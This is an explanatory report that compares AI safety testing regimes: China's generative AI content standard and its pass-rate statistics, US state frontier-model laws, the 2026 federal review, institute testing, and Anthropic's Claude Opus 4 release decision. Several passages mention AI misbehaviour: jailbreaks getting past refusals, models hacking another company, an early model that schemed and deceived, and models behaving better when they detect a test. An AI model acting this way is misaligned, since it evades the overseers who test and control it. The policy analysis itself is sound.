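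GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't repeat these instructions on reports and signatures, but it describes the checks in more detail and includes the expected result of each. A company filing now should therefore take its tests from the 2025 standard and ask the provincial office which report format it accepts.

The regulator also runs its own tests, and meeting the published pass marks is apparently not always enough to pass them. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot, and reviewing their training data. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and passed the second time after months of guesswork and advice from other companies.

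### The 31 types of risk

Appendix A of the standard sorts unacceptable content into five groups, and Appendix B sets the minimum number of test questions for each type.

| Group | Types | Examples | Questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography | At least 50 |
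| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | At least 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | At least 20 |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, breach of privacy | At least 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, answers that don't help the user | At least 20 |

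The first group combines content that many countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism, with political censorship. "Harming the national image" has no exception for accurate statements. A model would very probably lose marks for truthfully describing the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A foreign company that wants to use a Chinese test result as evidence of safety should ask for the results by type, because a model can raise its overall score by suppressing history as well as by protecting privacy.

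TC260-003 told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for these dangers. The 2025 standard omits this passage and has no separate type for them. A tester could place a question about nerve gas under harm to health or terrorism, but the standard doesn't require such a question.

### Testing the model's answers

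The company first has to build its own banks of test questions, because the standard sets minimum numbers but doesn't provide any questions. The *content bank* needs at least 2,000 questions that could provoke unsafe output, covering all 31 types. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The company should update the content and refusal banks at least once a month.

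It then runs four tests:

1. **Content judged by people.** Staff draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the content bank and read the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
2. **Content judged by software.** The company again draws at least 1,000 questions, but checks the answers with keywords or a *classification model*, which sorts text into categories. The pass mark is also 90%.
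3. **Questions to refuse.** Staff draw at least 300 questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. This bank covers only the 17 types in the first two groups.
4. **Questions to answer.** Staff draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The last test prevents a company from passing simply because its model refuses everything that sounds political. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot would fail a question in this test if it refused to explain how the National People's Congress works, and in the third test if it helped a user write a pamphlet calling for the Communist Party's overthrow.

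The content tests examine the model more than the system. The standard defines model-generated content as the original output before any other processing, so a company can't reach 90% by putting a filter between the model and the user. This makes the tests harder to pass for the many services that rely on such filters. The results are also a poor guide to what users will see. The travel company's filter might block an unsafe answer that counted as a failure in the test, or delete harmless hotel advice because it contains a banned word.

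Because the company writes the questions, it controls how hard they are. Most models will refuse a direct request for a job advertisement that excludes women, but a request to "keep the tone suitable for a young male team" is harder to judge. If one company's model scores 96% on direct questions and another's scores 91% on subtle ones, the second model may well be safer. Some of the companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, also helped to write the standard. Their experience probably made the methods more workable, but their involvement is another reason for the regulator to use its own questions.

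The banks must also cover every language and every kind of output that the service offers. A service that produces text, images, audio and video in Chinese and English has eight combinations. Dividing 2,000 questions evenly gives each combination 250, or about eight for each type of risk.

The pass marks differ in status. The standard's main text says providers "shall" ensure the 90% mark. The 95% and 5% marks for refusals appear only in Appendix B, which is labelled "for reference". The main text tells providers to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but sets no percentage for either.

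### Checking training data and records

Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company must check a random sample from it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, the company can't collect from that source. It checks the data again after collection and applies the same limit.

Further checks cover the training data as a whole. For each kind of data, people read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software screens at least 10% of the total, and at least 98% of what it screens must pass. The higher threshold for software makes sense if keywords miss problems that people notice. If the travel company trains on 500 million documents, the software has to screen at least 50 million, and the full collection could still pass with ten million documents that the software would flag.

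The privacy checks allow no failures. The assessor samples at least 4,000 items, and the company must have the person's consent or another legal basis for any personal information in them. By the $3/n$ rule, a clean sample of 4,000 suggests that fewer than about 0.08% of all items break the rule. This requirement is hard to meet for a model trained on web pages full of names, because the company can't realistically ask everyone mentioned for consent. The check for web pages whose owners have forbidden collection uses only 100 items, so even if all of them are clean, up to 3% of the self-collected data could still come from such pages.

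Much of the assessment involves no questions to the model at all:

| What the assessor does | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| Queries the model or service | Unsafe content, refusals, handling of copyright risks |
| Samples the training data | Illegal or harmful content, personal information, data that others forbade the company to collect |
| Reviews records | Checks on data sources, licences and contracts, training of data annotators, code audits, searches for backdoors, monitoring, assessments after major updates |
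| Inspects the service or interviews staff | Labels on AI-generated images, protection of minors, the opt-out from training, monitoring staff's knowledge of their duties |

A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. For this item, the assessor confirms that the company has a method for finding backdoors and has kept records of using it, but doesn't search the model for backdoors.

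The assessor also uses records to check general accuracy, apart from the questions on sensitive services such as medical information. The assessor checks that the company has technical measures to improve accuracy, but the standard sets no maximum error rate. The travel company could therefore meet this requirement with a document describing how its chatbot looks up train times, even if many of the times are wrong.

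### What a score of 95% proves

In the third test, a model passes a sample of 300 if it wrongly answers no more than 15 questions. Suppose its true rate of wrongly answering such questions is $p$. If the sample is random and the questions are independent, the probability of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{300}{k}p^k(1-p)^{300-k}$$

The table gives the result for several true rates. The last column shows what would happen if the limit were eight failures.

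| True rate of wrongly answering | Passes with up to 15 failures | Passes with up to 8 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Over 99% | 85% |
| 3% | 98% | 45% |
| 4% | 85% | 15% |
| 5% | 57% | 3% |
| 6% | 28% | Under 1% |
| 7% | 10% | Under 1% |

A model that wrongly answers exactly 5% of the questions passes 57% of the time, and one that wrongly answers 7% still passes about 10% of the time. A pass is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate is below 8%, but it doesn't establish that the rate is below 5%.

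To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%, the company could allow only eight failures, a measured refusal rate of 97.3%. If it allowed nine, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass more than 6% of the time. But a limit of eight would fail more than half of the models with a true failure rate of 3%, which are good enough. A larger sample would reduce this problem. With 1,000 questions, the limit could be 38 failures, and a model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass about 94% of the time. The company would need a bigger question bank, and although software can ask the extra questions with little effort, reading the answers would take much more work.

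The same reasoning applies to the content tests. A model whose answers are acceptable exactly 90% of the time will score at least 900 out of 1,000 in about 53% of samples.

The standard doesn't limit the number of attempts. An unchanged model with a true rate of 7% has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven independent samples. An assessor should ask how many times the company ran the test and see the failed runs. All these figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes.

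The figures also apply only to questions like those in the company's question bank. If the bank has no questions about a recent scandal, a score of 99% won't show how the model handles that topic.

### How a model can fail whole types of risk and pass

The pass mark for content applies to the combined score across all types of question. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on a particular type, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could give unsafe answers to every question on three types of this size, such as discrimination by gender, age and health, and still score about 92.5% if its other answers were acceptable.

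This model would probably fail the third test. The refusal bank has at least 20 questions on each kind of discrimination, so a sample of 300 would contain about 36 on those three types. If the model answered them all, it would far exceed the limit of 15.

The refusal test needn't cover the other 14 types. Seven of these are violations of other people's rights, and they need only 20 questions each, or 140 in total. In a bank of 2,000, they would make up 7% of the sample. A model that gave an unsafe answer to every question on these seven types, which include privacy, defamation and harm to health, could therefore still score 93% on content.

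The minimum numbers add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. It could use them to test its model's known weaknesses more thoroughly, or to raise the overall score by choosing subjects that the model handles well.

A separate pass mark for each type would prevent a model from passing if it failed every question of one type, but it would require more questions. A model that makes no errors on 25 privacy questions could still have a true failure rate of about 11% on that subject, compared with 1% if it makes none on 300. The standard sets only minimum numbers, so a company can choose to write 300 questions about privacy.

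### Published tests of Chinese models

The filing notices list services but not test results, so outsiders have to rely on researchers' own tests. The closest published match to the standard is *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), by Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom, which helped draft TC260-003. Like the standard, it has five areas and 31 categories. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise risky content, and open questions test whether it refuses risky requests. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the team used it to test two DeepSeek models and found weaknesses in both. Even this benchmark doesn't reproduce the official content test, because a model that can recognise a discriminatory sentence in a list might still write one.

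In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported a larger weakness. When its testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. This is consistent with a score of 95% on the Chinese refusal test, because a model can refuse plain requests and comply with disguised ones. The Chinese standard doesn't set a minimum number of jailbreak questions, so a company can pass with very few. Providers must monitor users' inputs for attacks once the service is running, but the assessor checks this through documents.

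Pan and Xu, in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The difference is consistent with the standard's incentives, but it doesn't prove that the standard caused it, because Chinese models also learn from a censored internet and their developers have many other reasons to be cautious.

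These results apply to particular versions, and the companies have since released newer ones. Researchers also often test a downloaded model without the filters used in the public service in China. Such tests are close to the standard's content test, but a Chinese user of the app may get a refusal where the researchers got an answer.

### Human-like companions

In 2026 China added rules for services that act as a friend, relative or partner. The CAC and four other authorities adopted the rules on 10 April, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and the rules took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools without such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional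 Interaction Services*.

Providers can't offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. They also can't flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. A provider must send the provincial regulator a safety assessment report in several situations, including when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (张 and 蔡, 2026, *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*). A provider may reach these thresholds long after launch, and the other triggers could apply even if it stays small.

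The 31 types are a poor basis for this assessment. A tester can ask a companion for advice on self-harm and judge the answer immediately, but emotional dependence may develop over weeks of conversations in which every answer looks kind and harmless. To test for this risk before launch, a company could simulate long conversations with users who say they have stopped seeing their friends, and check whether the companion encourages them to get back in touch. The test would not show how a lonely person would respond to the companion.

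More specific tests may follow. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, quotes Fan Kefeng, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, calling for supporting standards and encouraging providers to use official test environments, or sandboxes. His institute is listed first among the drafters of GB/T 45654-2025.

Some companies chose to withdraw features instead. Doubao and Qwen, two of China's largest chatbots, announced that they would close their user-built agents on the day the rules took effect, and Tencent's Yuanbao had removed a similar feature on 30 June. In an interview for *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the withdrawals to the cost of compliance and the uncertain risk. He points out that people disagree about what counts as emotional interaction. A company can't easily design a test for a rule if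 it doesn't know whether the rule covers its product. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 was a human-like companion.

### Enforcement

Much of the visible enforcement comes after launch. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, and companies that had not filed or registered were among its first targets. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei added a filing-number check to its app store, which can stop an unfiled app before it reaches many users. In Zhejiang province, the regulator had companies correct weaknesses through measures such as frequent *regression testing*, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether a change has broken something.

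The 14,000 products include some that the authorities pursued for other reasons, such as unlabelled AI content, so the figure isn't a count of companies that skipped the safety assessment. It still shows that the regulator looks for unfiled services and that many products reached the public with some kind of violation.

It is less certain that filed services meet the detailed requirements. Georgetown University's CSET, which translated the standard into English, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. The rules on updates are a likely weak point, because a company must reassess its model after an "important" update but the standard doesn't define "important". A developer that changes its model every two weeks has an incentive to call each change minor, and users can't tell from the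 filing number displayed in the app when the model was last tested.

The requirements on training data are also hard to enforce from outside the company. An official can ask a chatbot 1,000 questions in an afternoon and compare the answers with the company's report. Checking whether the company had consent to use the personal information in 500 million documents would take much longer and require access to its data and records. Companies therefore have more reason to worry about unsafe answers than about undocumented sources.

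## Testing a frontier model before release

US state laws on frontier models leave most testing decisions to the developer, whereas China's standard for generative AI services sets the number of test questions and the passing score. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but don't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. The federal government also has tests, but they are voluntary, and an important one is classified.

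### Which developers and risks the state laws cover

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) was a model for the other two, which repeat much of it word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

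All three laws set the threshold for a frontier model at $10^{26}$ training operations, the same figure as South Korea's high-compute duty. Later training counts towards the total. If a developer uses $9\times10^{25}$ operations for the original training and $2\times10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's large model probably isn't covered, because the definition of a developer depends on the computing power the company itself used.

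The heavier duties apply only to a *large frontier developer*, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller developer must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not test results. A start-up with revenue of $300 million could therefore release a model as capable as a larger rival's without disclosing whether it had tested for dangerous capabilities.

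The laws address *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information already available elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count. Testers therefore need to measure both whether a model's answers are dangerous and how much they add to what someone could find with an internet search.

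Most harms that other regimes test for fall outside this definition. A model could reject qualified job applicants because of their race, or give thousands of people bad medical advice one at a time, without creating a catastrophic risk.

### What a developer must publish

A large developer first writes and publishes a *frontier AI framework*, its rules for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, which can be risky long before public release.

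Before or at release, the developer publishes a report summarising the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A *system card*, the long safety document that many developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Because the report can appear at the same time as the model, outsiders may have no chance to object before release. Giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment under any of the three laws, so a developer can bring in outside testers without triggering the reporting requirement.

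| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Published, with yearly review | Published "in detail", with yearly review | Published, with yearly review |
| Risk assessment summary at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, in machine-readable form |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
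| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives California's start date, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the dates and penalties for Illinois. In all three states, the developer must report an incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties in the table.

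The definition of a *critical safety incident* is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A break-in like this probably wouldn't qualify unless it injured someone, caused enormous damage or involved the kind of deception described above.

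New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements. The office could demand more detail about tests, though the act doesn't expressly let it set pass marks.

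### How developers set their own limits

According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't prescribe particular standards for what they disclose. In its framework, a developer could promise to test a model with either a two-month trial involving human volunteers or a set of questions that software scores in an afternoon.

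Once a large developer publishes its framework, though, it must comply with it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model. If it skips this test to meet a launch date, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it first removes the promise, it can apparently release the model lawfully, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. A developer that never promised the test doesn't need to take these steps, so the law gives cautious developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

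The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can't truthfully say it found no dangerous capabilities if its own testers found some, but it can accurately report the results of a weak test. The penalty for one violation amounts to at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so damage to its reputation may matter more than the fine.

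### What an Illinois auditor can check

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a step beyond relying only on developers' own documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have access to technical experts in frontier model safety.

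Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

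Suppose a framework promises a trial before each release in which 40 volunteers without specialist training try to plan a biological attack on paper. Half of them may use the model and half only the internet. The developer will hold the model back if the first group scores more than twice as high as the second. An auditor can compare this promise with the trial's records and might find that:

- only 24 people took part;
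- they used a version of the model from before the last month of training;
- the model group scored 1.9 times as high as the other group, as the developer reported;
- the manager who approved the release had no authority to do so under the framework.

Every finding except the third is a deviation. The ratio of 1.9 is within the developer's limit, but with 12 people in each group, the true ratio could easily be above two. The auditor can explain this when describing the methods, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether a doubling is a safe limit or to test the model. A clean audit would therefore show that the developer had kept its promises, which is useful evidence only if the promises were good.

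The audit also doesn't have to come before release. A developer could release a model in February and receive the auditor's report in December. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Section 25 of the Illinois General Assembly's text lets the attorney general seek a penalty if the developer doesn't have an audit done, but the act doesn't require the developer to withdraw a model after a bad audit.

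### The federal order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that created a federal review of new models before release. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order doesn't use training computation as its threshold, so a model could be covered under federal policy but not under state law, or the reverse.

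The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Public release may come later. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

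The 30-day period is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. Even the full 30 days may be too short. If government testers find on the 26th day that a disguised request gets past the model's safeguards, the developer has four days to fix the fault, and the testers have almost no time to check the fix. The developer could postpone the release, but the order doesn't require it to.

The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause limits what officials can do under that section, but it can't stop Congress from passing a licensing law and doesn't cancel the government's powers under other laws. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company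 on security before they became available again. A developer that knows this may not feel entirely free to decline a voluntary review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how extensive a system it creates for reviewing models.

### The unpublished framework and the companies' pledge

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August but didn't publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended briefings, who told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who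 uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they will release, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can't recall a downloaded model or update its safeguards if somebody discovers a danger later. The state laws do apply to open models above the compute threshold.

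A developer also can't tell from public documents whether the framework covers its model. The threshold is classified, and the government shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, but it is less clear why the procedure has to be secret too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called that decision "baffling". Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published, and that officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI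 models remains hidden*.

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies at a meeting on the framework on 4 August, Forlini reported. Attending didn't commit them to anything, and CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* noted that the White House hadn't confirmed which companies would take part or whether any had agreed to submit models. Outside the framework, the government had already worked closely with OpenAI before the company launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

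Since then, the administration has turned to audits. On 30 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for the plan's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under it. The agreement could still bring in auditors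 a year before Illinois requires them.

### What the American and British institutes test

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute in Britain's science and technology department test frontier models by agreement with developers, but neither can block a release.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, adding to its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Doolpa's *CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment AI Testing Deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026). The same article cites reports that the developers will supply versions with the safeguards switched off. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model can do, and the normal version to measure how easily a user could get it to do those things. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other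 agencies contribute through a national security taskforce, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In late June the White House was still pressing Meta to join, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

In December 2024, the two institutes published one of the fullest public accounts of such a test, a joint examination of OpenAI's o1 before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and cautioned that they had limited time and resources. o1 solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45%), while the best earlier model in the American institute's comparison solved 14 (35%). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The institutes called their findings preliminary and did not say whether o1 was safe to release.

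Their work on safeguards has had clearer practical results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, though the effort needed varied greatly. Experts took about ten minutes to find a general way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

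These reports are useful to the public, but they cover only part of the institutes' work. Developers often learn much more than outsiders, because publishing details of a weakness could help an attacker. A system card's statement that an institute tested a model is therefore weak evidence by itself. A reader would also want to know which version the institute tested, for how long, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

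### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 shows how a developer's framework can lead to a release decision. Anthropic released the model in May 2025, before SB 53 applied, and has since released more capable models, but its framework already worked much like those described in the state laws.

Anthropic's framework set out increasingly strict safety levels. The company had to move a model to the third level if the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological, chemical or similar weapons and use them. Anthropic chose this threshold itself and didn't quantify "significantly".

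Anthropic then ran many tests, including a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while another could also use the model with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the internet-only group's plans an average score of 25% and the model group's plans 63%. This design fits the later state laws well because it separates the model's contribution from what people can already find online.

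Because the results didn't settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included software that checks conversations and blocks help with such weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

Apollo Research, an outside research organisation, tested an early version of the model, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing that version even inside the company. Anthropic concluded that later training had largely fixed the problem. The American and British institutes also tested the model for catastrophic risks before release, but the system card mentions their work only briefly.

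Anthropic designed the main trial, interpreted an ambiguous result and decided that the later version was good enough. It chose the more cautious option on weapons and published Apollo Research's criticism. SB 53 would require Anthropic to summarise its assessments and results, but would leave the same decisions to the company. A competitor that set its threshold higher could have released the same model without the extra safeguards.

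### Who should choose the tests

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, supports California's approach. Developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report also argues that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks, whereas disclosure gives legislators evidence for better rules later.

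The speed of AI progress supports this argument. The British institute found that models completed about 10% of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. A legislature that had written a test around those tasks would soon have needed a harder one. A developer can also look for dangers that no official test covers, especially in a new kind of product.

The main objection to letting developers decide whether their own tests are hard enough is that they profit from the release. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that runs a demanding test may delay its model while a rival launches. Results from different developers are also hard to compare, as when Chinese companies write their own question banks. An external test required of every developer would make results comparable and remove the advantage of choosing an easy test.

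Supporters of developer-chosen tests can argue that a fixed test leads companies to prepare for little else. Even under the detailed Chinese standard, a model can fail whole types of risk and still pass. External testers such as CAISI and the NSA can reduce this problem by keeping their questions secret and replacing them often, but then a developer can't easily challenge a mistaken result. Neither developer-chosen nor external tests can be fully trusted if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

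Verification is also weaker than "trust but verify" suggests. California doesn't require an audit, and the Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. Singer and his co-authors themselves say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Australia may give outsiders a larger role. On 10 November 2026, its Prime Minister proposed a plan for independent evaluation, but developers would need to look for legislation before treating it as a duty.

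The two approaches can work together. Developers are well placed to search for new dangers and should keep their freedom to design those tests. It is much harder to defend letting each developer decide alone how much help with a biological weapon is acceptable, since the people at risk have no say. A state could set a few common limits, have an outside body test every large developer's models against them with secret questions, and require a pass before release. It would need to update the limits quickly, hear appeals, and pay enough to recruit testers whom the developers also want to hire.

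## Turning a legal requirement into automated tests

Software can run a test only after someone has decided what to feed the system, how to score its output and what score is good enough. China's standard for generative AI services settles most of these questions in advance. Most other rules leave them open, so the organisation that has to comply must turn the legal wording into an evaluation suite itself. It can do so in six steps:

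1. Split the text into single duties.
2. Sort the duties by how someone could check them: by querying the system, by reading records or by human judgement.
3. Name the property that each query-based test has to measure.
4. Choose the data, metric, grader and pass mark.
5. If the law sets no pass mark, write down who set it and why.
6. Link each test to its clause.

Suppose a Canadian bank plans to launch a language-model assistant for its loan underwriters in June 2027. The assistant will read a mortgage file, which may contain 80 pages of payslips, bank statements, credit reports and emails, and write a one-page summary. An underwriter will then decide whether to approve the loan. Guideline E-23 covers AI models and takes effect a month before the launch, so it will apply to the assistant.

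The bank first gives the assistant a risk rating, because under E-23 the rating determines how thorough the review has to be. Summarising documents can count as low-risk, but this bank chooses a high rating because an underwriter who reads only the summary will carry any mistakes in it into the decision.

### Splitting the guideline into single duties

A single sentence in a legal requirement often contains several duties. Under E-23, for example, reviewers should validate that models are "properly specified, working as intended, and fit-for-purpose". An assistant for underwriters could work as intended and still be unfit for its purpose if it reports an applicant's total savings when they need to know where the money came from. The guideline's sentence on development data contains five duties: the data should be accurate, representative, compliant with privacy and other rules, traceable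 and timely.

Whoever splits the text should keep the qualifying words. OSFI lists what deployment should involve "as applicable" and what reviews "may" include. The bank can skip such an item but should record why. It should also record which version of the guideline it used, because an amendment could add duties.

A language model can draft the list of duties, but someone has to check it. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) presents 339 imaginary AI systems for testing tools that help companies apply the EU AI Act. One tool scored 0.87 out of 1 at recognising prohibited systems and 0.85 at recognising high-risk ones, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A language model wrote the scenarios, and descriptions of real systems may well be harder to classify. If a tool like this misses a duty in E-23, the bank won't write a test for it,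 so a compliance officer should compare the draft with the guideline line by line.

### Three ways to check a duty

The bank can check some duties by querying the assistant. For example, E-23 calls for "tests demonstrating that the model operates as expected in the production environment", which requires running the model.

For other duties, the evidence is in records. The bank's inventory should include the model's version, approver, approved uses, limitations and next review date. Software can find an empty field, but it can't check whether the limitations listed are the right ones.

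The remaining duties need human judgement. For instance, the model's owner should state a "well-defined purpose", and only a person can decide whether "helping underwriters work faster" is defined well enough.

Some duties need more than one method. To check that test files are representative, software can compare the share of French files in the sample with their share in the bank's business, but a person has to decide which differences matter.

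### Naming the property

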